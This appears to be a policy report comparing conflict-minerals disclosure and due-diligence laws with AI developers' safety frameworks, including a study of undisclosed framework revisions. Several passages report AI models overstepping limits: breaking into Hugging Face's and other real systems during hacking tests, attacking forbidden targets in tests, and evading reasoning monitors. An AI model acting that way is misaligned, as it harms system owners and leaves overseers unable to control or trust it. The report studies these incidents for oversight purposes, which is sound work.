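Before the first reports, the SEC expected compliance to cost $3 billion to $4 billion in the first year. The National Association of Manufacturers predicted $9 billion to $16 billion. Companies seem to have spent much less. The House committee's leaders cite a 2015 estimate of $709 million and six million hours of staff time. That averages roughly $540,000 and 4,500 hours for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014. The average is only a rough guide, because a company with ten suppliers has far less to do than one with a thousand.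 The forecasts may also have included costs to suppliers that the later estimate left out. But even if the true cost was several times higher, the manufacturers' forecast was too high.

Later years should have been cheaper for most companies, because much of the expense lies in setting up a tracing system and companies now share the tools. In 2023, 93 percent of companies that surveyed their suppliers used the same standard questionnaire, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template. Half a million dollars is a modest sum for a large manufacturer, but it is a lot to spend on a report that leaves the minerals' origin unknown.

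### Whether readers punish bad reports

The law leaves punishment mainly to the public, so it matters whether customers and investors react to what companies disclose. An experiment by the legal scholars Adam Chilton and Galit Sarfaty gave an early reason to doubt that they do. They showed people invented disclosures like those California requires on slavery in supply chains. On a 100-point scale, a disclosure describing thorough due diligence scored on average only three points higher than a poor one. People reacted favourably even to companies that had done very little.

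Maciá tested the idea by comparing companies' conflict minerals filings with their revenues and share prices. She used filings from 2014 to 2016, before the SEC's staff relaxed the due diligence requirement, and classified them by how likely it seemed that the company's purchases supported the conflict. A company that bought Congolese metal from certified mines and smelters did not count as high risk merely because of where the metal came from.

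Companies that disclosed a higher risk had higher revenues and better stock returns than those that disclosed a lower risk, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The number of companies reporting a higher risk also grew over the period. Maciá concludes that neither customers nor investors were disciplining companies with troubling supply chains.

Her explanation is that readers take the reports as evidence about the company rather than about Congo. Metals are so difficult to trace that a confident claim to be free of conflict minerals may look implausible. A company that admits to a risk seems honest, or seems to be concentrating on profit, and investors like both. If this is right, it is a problem for any rule that relies on companies to admit their risks, because the admission improves their reputation.

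This probably doesn't explain the revenues. Baik and colleagues found that people downloaded the average company's report from the SEC's website only 84 times a year. Some readers will have found the reports elsewhere, but a large manufacturer's customers can hardly have rewarded it for a document that so few of them had seen. More likely, companies that disclosed a higher risk differed in some other way that also helped their sales. Maciá notes in her introduction that the effect on revenues was not statistically significant, so the result for share prices deserves more weight. Either way, the study provides no evidence that readers punished the companies they were supposed to punish.

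An earlier study by Fayez Elayan and colleagues did find that share prices fell when companies disclosed that they bought from the region. Maciá objects that the study covers only one year and does not separate certified sources from others. If the result holds, it is discouraging, because investors were penalising companies for buying from Congo at all, even from mines that paid no armed group, and the simplest way to avoid that penalty is to leave.

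Maciá found one group of companies for which the theory seemed to work. The Responsible Sourcing Network, a non-profit, scored companies in the industries most exposed to conflict minerals on their due diligence and their plans to improve it. Companies with higher scores had higher revenues in the following quarters. Maciá suggests that the non-profit helped by turning long filings into something customers could grasp quickly. It also looked only at the companies whose decisions mattered most, and judged them on what they did, which companies can describe fairly accurately, rather than on where all their metal came from.

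These differences all occurred together, so the study can't show which of them mattered, if any did. A well-run company may also be good at both due diligence and selling its products. Still, the result suggests that a disclosure rule should not depend on the public reading the original documents. Someone may also need to compare and score AI safety frameworks, which are likewise mostly about what a company does.

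### Public attention and certified smelters

Companies might change their behaviour for fear of bad publicity even if the market rarely punishes them. To test this, Baik and colleagues counted how often people, as opposed to automated programs, downloaded each company's report, and compared the count with what the company reported two years later. The gap gives companies time to react, change their purchases and report the change.

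Baik and colleagues measured responsible sourcing by the share of a company's smelters with a conflict-free certificate from the main industry programme, and by whether the company suspended or ended its dealings with risky suppliers after attempts to improve them had failed. For every 100 additional downloads, the certified share was 1.2 percentage points higher, and the likelihood that the company cut off such suppliers was 4.5 percent higher. They allowed for differences in size, profitability and industry, among other things.

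This is evidence that attention matters, but the effect is small. The average certified share rose from 45 percent in 2014 to 82 percent in 2018, and public attention would account for about one percentage point of that rise at a company with the average 84 downloads. The comparison is also between different companies, and those with more downloads may already have been more concerned about their suppliers. It covers only companies that published enough about their smelters to calculate a share, and these may be the more conscientious ones.

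A manufacturer could raise this share without changing smelters if the ones it already used became certified. In the data that Baik and colleagues used, the number of certified smelters grew from 64 in 2014 to 187 in 2016. That may still be progress, especially if the smelters obtained certificates because their customers asked. Baik and colleagues also found that a smelter appeared in about 23 more companies' reports once it was certified, after allowing for lasting differences between smelters and for events in each country. Certified smelters appeared in 291 reports on average, so this shift is also modest.

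The findings of Maciá and of Baik and colleagues are compatible, because a company may act to avoid a scandal that never comes. Maciá measured whether companies lost money after a bad report, and Baik and colleagues measured whether they changed their sourcing when more people were reading. The pressure may also come from business customers rather than the public. One person in the industry told GAO that companies keep reporting because of market pressure and fear of losing business. Some companies also give customers information that they leave out of their SEC filings, and counting downloads from the SEC's website would not capture this.

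## European due diligence laws

The American rule requires companies to report on their minerals but not to change what they buy. Since 2017, European lawmakers have tried to make companies act on what they find. One of their laws covers the four conflict minerals. Others cover human rights and the environment in every industry, and governments or courts can enforce these with fines, orders or damages.

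### The Conflict Minerals Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/821* (2017), known as the Conflict Minerals Regulation, makes the OECD's voluntary steps mandatory for companies that import tin, tantalum, tungsten, their ores or gold into the EU. Importers have had to comply since 1 January 2021. They are closer to the mine in the supply chain than the manufacturers who file in the United States, and many buy directly from smelters. The Regulation applies to metal from anywhere in the world. The research organisation RAND Europe keeps a list of conflict-affected and high-risk areas for the EU, which includes all of the DRC and parts of Colombia, Nigeria and Myanmar, but importers must also look for risks in places not on the list.

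A company that imports 150 tonnes of unworked tin a year from a smelter in Malaysia must comply, because the threshold is 100 tonnes. It follows the OECD's steps on policy and contracts, sets up a channel for complaints and records every smelter in its tin supply chain. If independent audits show that all these smelters meet the standard, the importer can rely on those audits. Otherwise it has to find out where the ore came from, assess the risk itself and pay an auditor to examine its own due diligence. The importer must also act on any risk it finds and report every year, both of which the OECD only recommends.

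The thresholds exempt small importers while covering at least 95 percent of the volume of each metal. In 2022, only 477 of 8,286 importers were above them. But weight is a poor guide to risk for gold, because an importer can bring in just under 100 kilograms a year, worth millions of euros, without any checks.

A larger gap is that the EU rules do not cover finished goods, so a laptop assembled in China can enter the EU without anyone having to check its tin or tantalum. Most of the products containing these metals that Europeans buy are manufactured before they reach the EU, according to *The EU Conflict Minerals Regulation* (Hoex, Sépulchre and Moor, 2023), an evaluation by the research institute IPIS and the peace organisation PAX.

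### Two early evaluations

National authorities check importers after the fact by reading their records and sometimes visiting them. If an authority finds a breach of the Regulation, it must notify the importer of what to put right. Each country sets its own rules on breaches, and lawmakers left open whether every authority should be able to penalise importers that persistently fail to comply.

The European Commission's *Review of the functioning and effectiveness of Regulation (EU) 2017/821* (2024) found little effect in mineral-producing countries that it could attribute to the Regulation. It drew on a study by outside consultants, who did fieldwork in the DRC and Colombia, studied other countries remotely, and interviewed companies and officials. In the DRC, few people knew of the European law, though many knew the OECD's steps and the American rule. If a Congolese exporter now keeps better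 records, any of the three could be the reason, and the consultants had no comparison group to separate their effects.

This is weak evidence that the Regulation cannot work, because the research ended in the first half of 2023 and the EU buys little directly from the DRC. In 2022 it bought 7 percent of the country's tantalum exports, 3 percent of its tungsten and almost none of its tin or gold. More Congolese metal presumably reaches the EU through smelters in other countries, but its origin is then much harder to establish.

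The review contains more detail on how well the authorities enforced the law. Of the EU's 27 countries, 22 submitted reports on 2022, and only 12 of those had started or planned checks. Some of the rest had no importers above the thresholds, while Poland had not yet passed the law its inspectors needed. Qualified auditors were scarce. Most importers already relied on industry audit schemes, but in most checks on these companies, the importer could not tell inspectors which country its minerals came from.

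Hoex and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from documents and interviews, including with ten of the national authorities. They found no notable impact along supply chains. They also found no noticeable withdrawal from conflict areas, though the law did not cause this. Their explanation is that importers seldom know which mine their minerals come from, so the stricter duties for minerals from conflict areas had not come into play. They want importers to trace every purchase back to the mine.

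The effect of a duty to act on known risks therefore depends on how thoroughly the law requires companies to look for them. A law that required AI developers to respond to dangerous capabilities, but let them decide how hard to test for them, would have the same weakness.

The European Commission was slow to provide help it had promised importers. It was supposed to publish a list of responsible smelters that importers could buy from without arranging their own audits, but it first had to recognise the industry's audit schemes. The Responsible Minerals Initiative applied for recognition in June 2019, according to the Commission's decision on the scheme. The Commission granted it more than six years later, according to its *First supply chain due diligence scheme recognised under Conflict Minerals Regulation* (2025). A second review of the Regulation is under way. *How EU Regulations Are Changing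 3TG Conflict Minerals Compliance*, a guide by the software company Z2Data, reports that the Commission invited bids for the supporting study in June 2026.

### The French duty of vigilance

France passed a broader law in March 2017 and left much of its enforcement to the people affected. It applies to companies that employ at least 5,000 people in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. Each company must publish and carry out a vigilance plan. The plan contains a map of the serious risks to people and the environment, regular checks on subsidiaries and suppliers, measures to prevent harm, a system for reporting risks, and a way to monitor whether the measures work.

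Anyone with a legitimate interest, such as a trade union or a charity, can give a company formal notice that it is breaking the law. If the company has not complied within three months, a court can order it to do so and charge it for each day of delay. The company also faces civil liability, which means that people who have suffered harm can claim damages from it if a proper plan would have prevented that harm.

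The first judgment on the content of a plan concerned La Poste, the French postal service. A union sued it in 2020 over undocumented workers in its subsidiaries. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered La Poste to write a proper risk map, base its checks on subcontractors on that map, consult unions on its alert system and publish a system for monitoring its measures. An appeal court upheld the ruling in June 2025. According to *First judgment on the merits based on the French “duty of vigilance”*, an analysis by the law firm Gide, the judges found the risk map too general and the long table of indicators unconnected to the harms it was supposed to prevent.

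After five years of litigation, the judges ordered La Poste to write a better plan, but the union did not get the daily penalty of €50,000 or the full list of suppliers it had asked for. Baker McKenzie's *First conviction of a company* adds that La Poste could keep its detailed risk map confidential as long as the public version identified the risks precisely. The judges read the plan closely and assessed whether its parts fitted together, a test that many of the American filings would probably fail.

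### Yves Rocher and the dismissed workers

On 12 March 2026 a court ordered a French company to pay damages under the law for the first time. The company, the cosmetics group Yves Rocher, had bought a majority stake in a Turkish manufacturer in 2012. In early 2018 a union, Petrol-İş, began recruiting at the manufacturer's factory near Istanbul, and within months 157 of the 379 workers had joined. The manufacturer then dismissed 132 employees, many of whom had taken part in the campaign. *The Yves Rocher Judgment*, by Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen, describes how the French parent commissioned an audit that summer and negotiated a settlement with most of the workers in 2019.

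Eighty-one former employees sued in Paris, along with the union and two French charities. Yves Rocher argued that Turkish law applied and that the claims had been filed too late under that law. The court applied French law because parliament had meant the duty to cover harm abroad. It dismissed the claims of the 72 workers who had accepted the settlement, leaving nine former employees in the case.

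The court found the parent company at fault because the risk maps in its 2017 and 2018 plans covered suppliers but left out the group's own subsidiaries. The dismissals alone did not establish fault, since the law does not require a company to prevent every harm. A company may deal with the worst risks first, but it can't leave out a whole category of risk without assessing it.

The link between the plan and the dismissals was harder to establish. Yves Rocher said that local managers had dismissed the workers, and that a better plan would at most have improved the chances of preventing the dismissals. The court replied that the company already had the information it needed. Auditors had warned before the 2012 purchase that Turkish companies tended to obstruct unions. The parent company's intervention in 2018 also showed that it had the power to act. The judges concluded that Yves Rocher could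 have prevented the harm by taking the risk into account in time.

Bright and colleagues report that legal scholars have heavily criticized this reasoning. It comes close to presuming that any harm missing from a risk map happened because of the omission, although managers can ignore a warning in a map as easily as one in an old audit. The court also used the company's attempt to repair the damage as evidence against it. That could discourage other companies from trying to repair harm, although the settlement protected Yves Rocher from 72 of the 81 workers' claims.

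The court awarded small sums. Bright and colleagues say that six workers received €8,000 each, but the court's press release, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l'affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (2026), gives €8,000 as the total for the workers. The union received €40,000 and the charities a symbolic euro. Even on the higher figure, the company owed less than €90,000, almost eight years after the first dismissals. The claimants had dropped their demand for a better plan because the company sold the Turkish business in 2024.

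The reasoning in the Yves Rocher ruling matters more than the money. The court treated the company's failure to look for problems as a fault in itself, whereas disclosure rules can reward a company for not looking. The company's old files showed what it would have found. Under a similar law, an AI developer would take a legal risk by omitting a test for a danger that its own staff or published research had already pointed to.

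### Harm done by customers

A second judgment in 2026 dealt with harm from the use of a product. Four environmental groups and the city of Paris had sued the oil company TotalEnergies in 2020. Its vigilance plan covered the greenhouse gases from its own operations and the electricity it bought, but not those that customers release when they burn its oil and gas. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026) held that the plan was incomplete, because anyone who extracts, refines and sells a barrel of oil can be sure somebody will burn it.

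The court gave TotalEnergies six months to add these emissions to its risk map, together with measures to address them. The company has appealed, according to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), but the order applies in the meantime. The case returns to court in January 2027. The judges refused to prescribe detailed measures or a target for cutting emissions. The company chooses its own measures, and the judges can decide whether they are concrete and suited to the risks.

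The argument about the barrel of oil would only partly work against an AI developer. Nearly all oil is burned, but very few users of a model try to build a weapon with it, so a court would have to rely on whether the developer could foresee the misuse. The remedy is easier to transfer because a court can order a developer to complete a plan before anyone is hurt. Damages require a victim, and after a catastrophe the developer might be unable to pay them.

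### Fines and public contracts in Germany

Under Germany's Supply Chain Act of 2021, the state can fine companies that break the law and exclude them from public contracts (Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, 2025, *Supply Chain Due Diligence*, a note for the EU Tax Observatory). An agency that can impose fines doesn't have to wait for a dismissed worker to find a lawyer in another country. Exclusion from public contracts is a serious threat to a company that builds trains, for example, but no threat to one that sells nothing to the government.

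In 2025 the German cabinet, saying that it wanted to reduce bureaucracy, proposed a draft reform that would ease the reporting duties and punish only "serious cases". Depending on how officials interpret "serious", a company with a poor risk analysis but no known victims might escape any penalty, even though a correction would do the most good at that stage.

### The EU directive and the cuts of 2026

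The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in June 2024, was supposed to combine the two methods across the whole EU. National authorities would fine companies that failed to look for and address harm to people and the environment, and victims could sue under a common rule on liability. Before any company had to comply, the EU cut the directive back through a package of amendments called Omnibus I, which entered into force on 18 March 2026. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm, and Accountancy Europe (2026), an association of accountants' bodies, list the main changes:

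| | Directive of 2024 | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Companies monitor their measures | Every year | Every five years |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Civil liability | Common EU rule | Mainly national law |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |

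The new thresholds removed about 70 percent of the companies from the directive's scope. The research group SOMO counts 2,907 that remain, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that follows such laws. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, so there is no record yet of how companies behave under it.

The final directive still covers a company's wider "chain of activities", not just its direct suppliers, and lets companies concentrate on where the risk is greatest. One option during the negotiations was to limit the duty to direct suppliers, which would have made the directive nearly useless for conflict minerals because they enter the chain much earlier. However, according to the law firm Noerr, a company may ask a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it cannot reasonably get it any other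 way.

Supporters of the cuts argued that the duties were too expensive and doubted that they worked. The restriction on questions addresses a real complaint, since large companies tend to pass the work on to small suppliers by sending them questionnaires. The doubts about effectiveness also have some support, as the Conflict Minerals Regulation had shown little effect after more than two years.

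Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin reply that the costs are modest. They estimate that companies under the American minerals rule spent €30,000 to €70,000 a year on internal compliance. They also warn that shallower checks make it easier to hide the origin of minerals by trading them through secretive jurisdictions. But their evidence on costs is limited, because the American rule concerns four metals, while the directive covers a long list of harms across everything a company buys, which must cost more.

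One argument for a higher threshold is that the largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers. Cost is a weaker argument against civil liability, because a careful company pays for little beyond insurance and legal advice unless somebody sues. Opponents of civil liability can answer that the Yves Rocher ruling makes it hard for even a careful company to know when it is safe. A review clause allows the EU to return to the question. Until then, a victim's chances depend on the country in which the parent company is based. The French law still allows a dismissed worker in Turkey to sue in Paris, and French judges applied it in full while the EU was weakening its own law.

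## AI developers' safety frameworks and how they are revised

AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them, whereas companies covered by the European due diligence laws have to meet duties set by lawmakers. OpenAI's framework is the most useful one to follow in detail because in August 2026, when its model Astra seemed to be crossing the highest threshold for cyberattacks, the company had to apply rules it had written 16 months earlier.

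### OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical.

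A model reaches the High threshold for cyberattacks if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit attackers, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

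OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. The added requirement is there because an insider could misuse a Critical model, someone could steal it, or it could do harm on its own. OpenAI's strictest rule is that it will "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. As of April 2025 it had not specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

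OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available tools, because a determined attacker may get past the refusals. It still treats the result as a lower limit on what the model can do. If the scores are inconclusive, it can ask experts to investigate by hand or bring in outside testers.

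OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and recommends safeguards. Top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside experts may advise, but nobody outside the company and its board has to agree. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that does the underlying work, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

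### How OpenAI applied the rules to Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

Another of OpenAI's unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the model's hacking skills. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to both events. The company paused reinforcement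 learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is debatable. On a strict reading, it should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, because it had not published a standard for Critical models. Instead it continued the training and tests that met its new security requirements. In its defence, OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and it was writing the missing requirements while this work continued. But it was therefore setting the standard when it already had a valuable model that would have to meet it.

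OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but apparently did not. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it classified Astra as Critical using the 2025 definition.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for that decision. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days. In trials led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

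OpenAI then trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. It refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because an attacker can keep trying after a refusal, much still depends on the other safeguards. Separate systems look for misuse, check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

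OpenAI also tested whether Astra would behave like the model that broke into Hugging Face. For this test, OpenAI set very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after these targets in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Under the framework, the company must publish the scope of its tests, the results, its reasons for releasing the model and, for a model this capable, the safeguards. It may leave out details to protect safety or trade secrets. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Readers therefore learned about a weakness in one of the main safeguards,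 but they still have to rely on OpenAI's judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### How Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks differ

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has fewer fixed rules. For each capability threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what Anthropic thinks every developer should do. The second list is more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers do not. Many of the policy's recommendations call for a "strong argument" that a risk is under control, because Anthropic thinks it is too early to specify the tests in detail. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which weigh the danger of its models against their benefits, and aims to have independent experts review them. The first version of the policy was stricter. It committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment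 if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is closer to OpenAI's. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels". Version 3.1 added "tracked" levels in some areas and raised the standard of security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes these changes but finds the governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement.

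### How Zhu measured undisclosed changes

Anyone who wants to hold a developer to its framework needs to know when a commitment has changed. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute completed the first systematic study of such changes, *Silent Revision*, in September 2026. Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and each company's own account of what it had changed, such as a list of changes, an announcement or a redline (a copy with every edit marked). Seven of the twelve had published more than one numbered or dated version.

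Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however weakly, so "we may" counts as well as "we must". A change is material if it adds a commitment or alters what an existing one covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a result.

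Each material change then falls into one of three groups. It is announced if a reader of the company's account alone would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the kind of commitment, but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. The silent revision rate has two forms:

Strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

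Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

When Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, for example, it made 27 material changes. It announced 14, partially announced 10 and did not announce the other 3. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is 13 ÷ 27, or 48 percent. The lenient rate, which does not, is 3 ÷ 27, or 11 percent. Both rates were the lowest in the study. Microsoft's were the highest, at 86 and 62 percent.

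These three changes show how the groups differ:

| Developer and year | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | What readers learned from the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pause training or delay release if safety measures fall behind | "Act promptly to reduce interim risk" | Nothing about this change |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A threshold at which AI progress has sped up substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | The same, but compared with "historical rates" and without a number | The company had "sharpened" its definitions |
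| Meta, 2026 | Do not release a model that reaches the "high" risk level | Release it if safeguards bring the risk down | The exact change |

### What Zhu found

The companies described their changes for eight of the twelve pairs of framework versions. The other four pairs all belong to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which published no account of its changes. Across the eight pairs, 252 of 392 material changes were silent or only partially announced, a strict rate of 64 percent. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 30 percent. The partially announced changes, about a third of the total, were ones the company hinted at but a reader could identify only by comparing the two versions.

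Long explanations didn't do much to ensure that changes were fully announced. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, but 58 of the 86 material changes were silent or only partially announced. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words and listed six changes. Companies that listed more changes tended to have lower strict rates, though eight pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

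A redline shows readers what changed in a revised framework, but they must still work out which edits matter. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, and it didn't publish one for its largest revision. Zhu checked one redline in full and found that it marked all five material changes, two of which a reader could not have fully understood from the company's other notes. Developers also replaced nine files without changing the version label, and two of the new files contained material changes.

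Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75 percent) loosened the commitment by weakening it, removing it or, in just eight cases, moving it to another document. This count excludes 173 new commitments. If these count as strengthening, the share of changes that loosened a framework falls to about 48 percent. The frameworks therefore seem to have gained commitments in some places while becoming less strict in others.

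Developers were also less open about weakening their frameworks than about strengthening them. Under the strict standard, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs, though sometimes only slightly. Under the lenient standard, the overall gap nearly disappears, with 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings silent. So developers left out weakenings altogether about as often as strengthenings, but described them more vaguely. The result is less certain than it looks, because Zhu's test treats each change as independent, although changes in the same revision share authors and an announcement.

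### How far to trust the figures

One of Anthropic's Claude AI models did most of the first round of sorting. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 cases individually and spot-checked the rest. Further runs of Claude repeated the sorting, and Zhu rechecked every case where their results differed from the existing one. No other person sorted the cases independently. Zhu wrote the rules, expected a certain result and settled the disagreements, so the checks mainly show that different Claude models apply the same rules in similar ways. Claude was also assessing Anthropic's own framework alongside those of Anthropic's competitors.

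The hardest decision was whether a company had fully or only partially announced a change. Two other Claude models agreed with Zhu on the three groups less often than researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. During the review, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent as many cases moved from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, so it is safer to cite. But the strict rate also depends on how finely one divides a document, and it fell to 49 percent when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments.

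Nobody has measured the same thing in another industry, so it's hard to know whether 64 percent is unusual. The study also doesn't establish why companies left changes out. An employee who writes a list of changes may remember additions better than small cuts.

Weakening a commitment may also improve it. A developer may find that a test was uninformative, or that a threshold triggered costly safeguards for harmless models. Anthropic (2026) attributed its largest revision partly to what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. Google DeepMind may have dropped "twice the rate" because nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. Under Zhu's rules, all these changes would count as weakening, because the rules compare what the developer has to do, not how safe the result is.

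The case for letting developers revise their frameworks is strong in a field that changes this fast, but they can still be clear about which commitments they revised and explain what they learned. If Google DeepMind had said it was removing the number because it could not measure it, readers could have judged that argument. California already requires developers to justify material changes, but the justification does not have to list every change.

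Companies are also moving some commitments into separate documents on legal requirements, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Readers now have to track several documents to find out whether a commitment has disappeared.

### Whether developers keep their commitments

The best evidence across companies concerns earlier promises, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which Bengio and colleagues cite in the second International AI Safety Report. The average company earned just over half of the available points, and OpenAI did best, with 83 percent. Eleven companies received no points for their promise to protect model weights from theft.

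A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Some of the eleven may protect their weights well and say nothing about it, perhaps for good security reasons. But outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they can't check, and the safety frameworks contain many such promises.

There is some evidence that developers act on their frameworks. In 2025, several added safeguards against biological weapons as a precaution. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, and it estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing being monitored. A company that saw its framework as mere publicity would be unlikely to accept that delay and expense. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing break-in, so it might have done much of this without a framework.

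The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework more than a clear breach of it. The framework required safeguards against a misbehaving model during "large-scale internal deployment" of models at the High level for cyberattack capability, but a test may not have counted as such a deployment. After testing this in retrospect, OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for released models would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company had the right safeguards but had not applied them to a model that could already do damage. Axios reports that Anthropic later found its own models had also broken into real systems during tests.

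A developer can also withdraw a commitment before it has to act on it. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause training a model if it became too capable for the company's security measures. The commitment that replaced this one applies mainly when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors. Anthropic explained the change openly, so it counts as an announced change in Zhu's study. A record of kept and broken promises would omit it, because the promise was withdrawn rather than broken.

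No study appears to have shown that safety frameworks reduce harm. The closest evidence comes from tests such as OpenAI's, in which its model Astra refused more harmful requests and stopped attacking forbidden targets. A model that behaves better in tests is probably safer in use, but OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and nobody knows how Astra would have behaved without the framework. Comparing developers would also be difficult, because the companies with the most detailed frameworks also build some of the most capable models.

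### Who writes the standard

Minerals companies report against standards that others wrote. A smelter can't extend the OECD's six-month limit for dealing with soldiers at a roadblock, and a phone manufacturer can't change the SEC's rule, although manufacturers did challenge it in court. When the SEC's staff relaxed that rule in 2014 and 2017, they did so publicly and for every company that files. Minerals companies do have some influence over their standards, since their industry association wrote the questionnaire that most of them use and runs a large audit programme for smelters. But a manufacturer that can't trace its tin has to report that it could not determine the origin, and readers can compare this with what other companies reported under the same rule. An AI developer sets the threshold in its own safety framework, decides whether its model has crossed it, and can later change it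 for itself alone. It can also revise the framework often, as Anthropic did when it revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. If a developer's model fails to meet the standard, the developer can change the standard, and readers may have to compare the two versions line by line to notice.

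## Laws that require AI developers to publish safety frameworks

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and to follow it. They still write the framework themselves and can change it, but they can now be fined for breaking it. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union goes further, with a detailed code on what a framework should contain and fines tied to a company's turnover.

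### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers covered by the act must still publish basic facts about their models, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act sets penalties only for large developers.

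A large developer's framework must cover ten topics. It must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds and tests models against them, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights, the response to incidents, and the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use. The other topics are industry standards, internal governance and updates to the framework. The act doesn't limit how high a threshold can be or require a minimum level of safeguards, so a developer with lax rules can comply by describing them.

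The act defines the catastrophic risks that the framework must address as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which starts at thousands of casualties.

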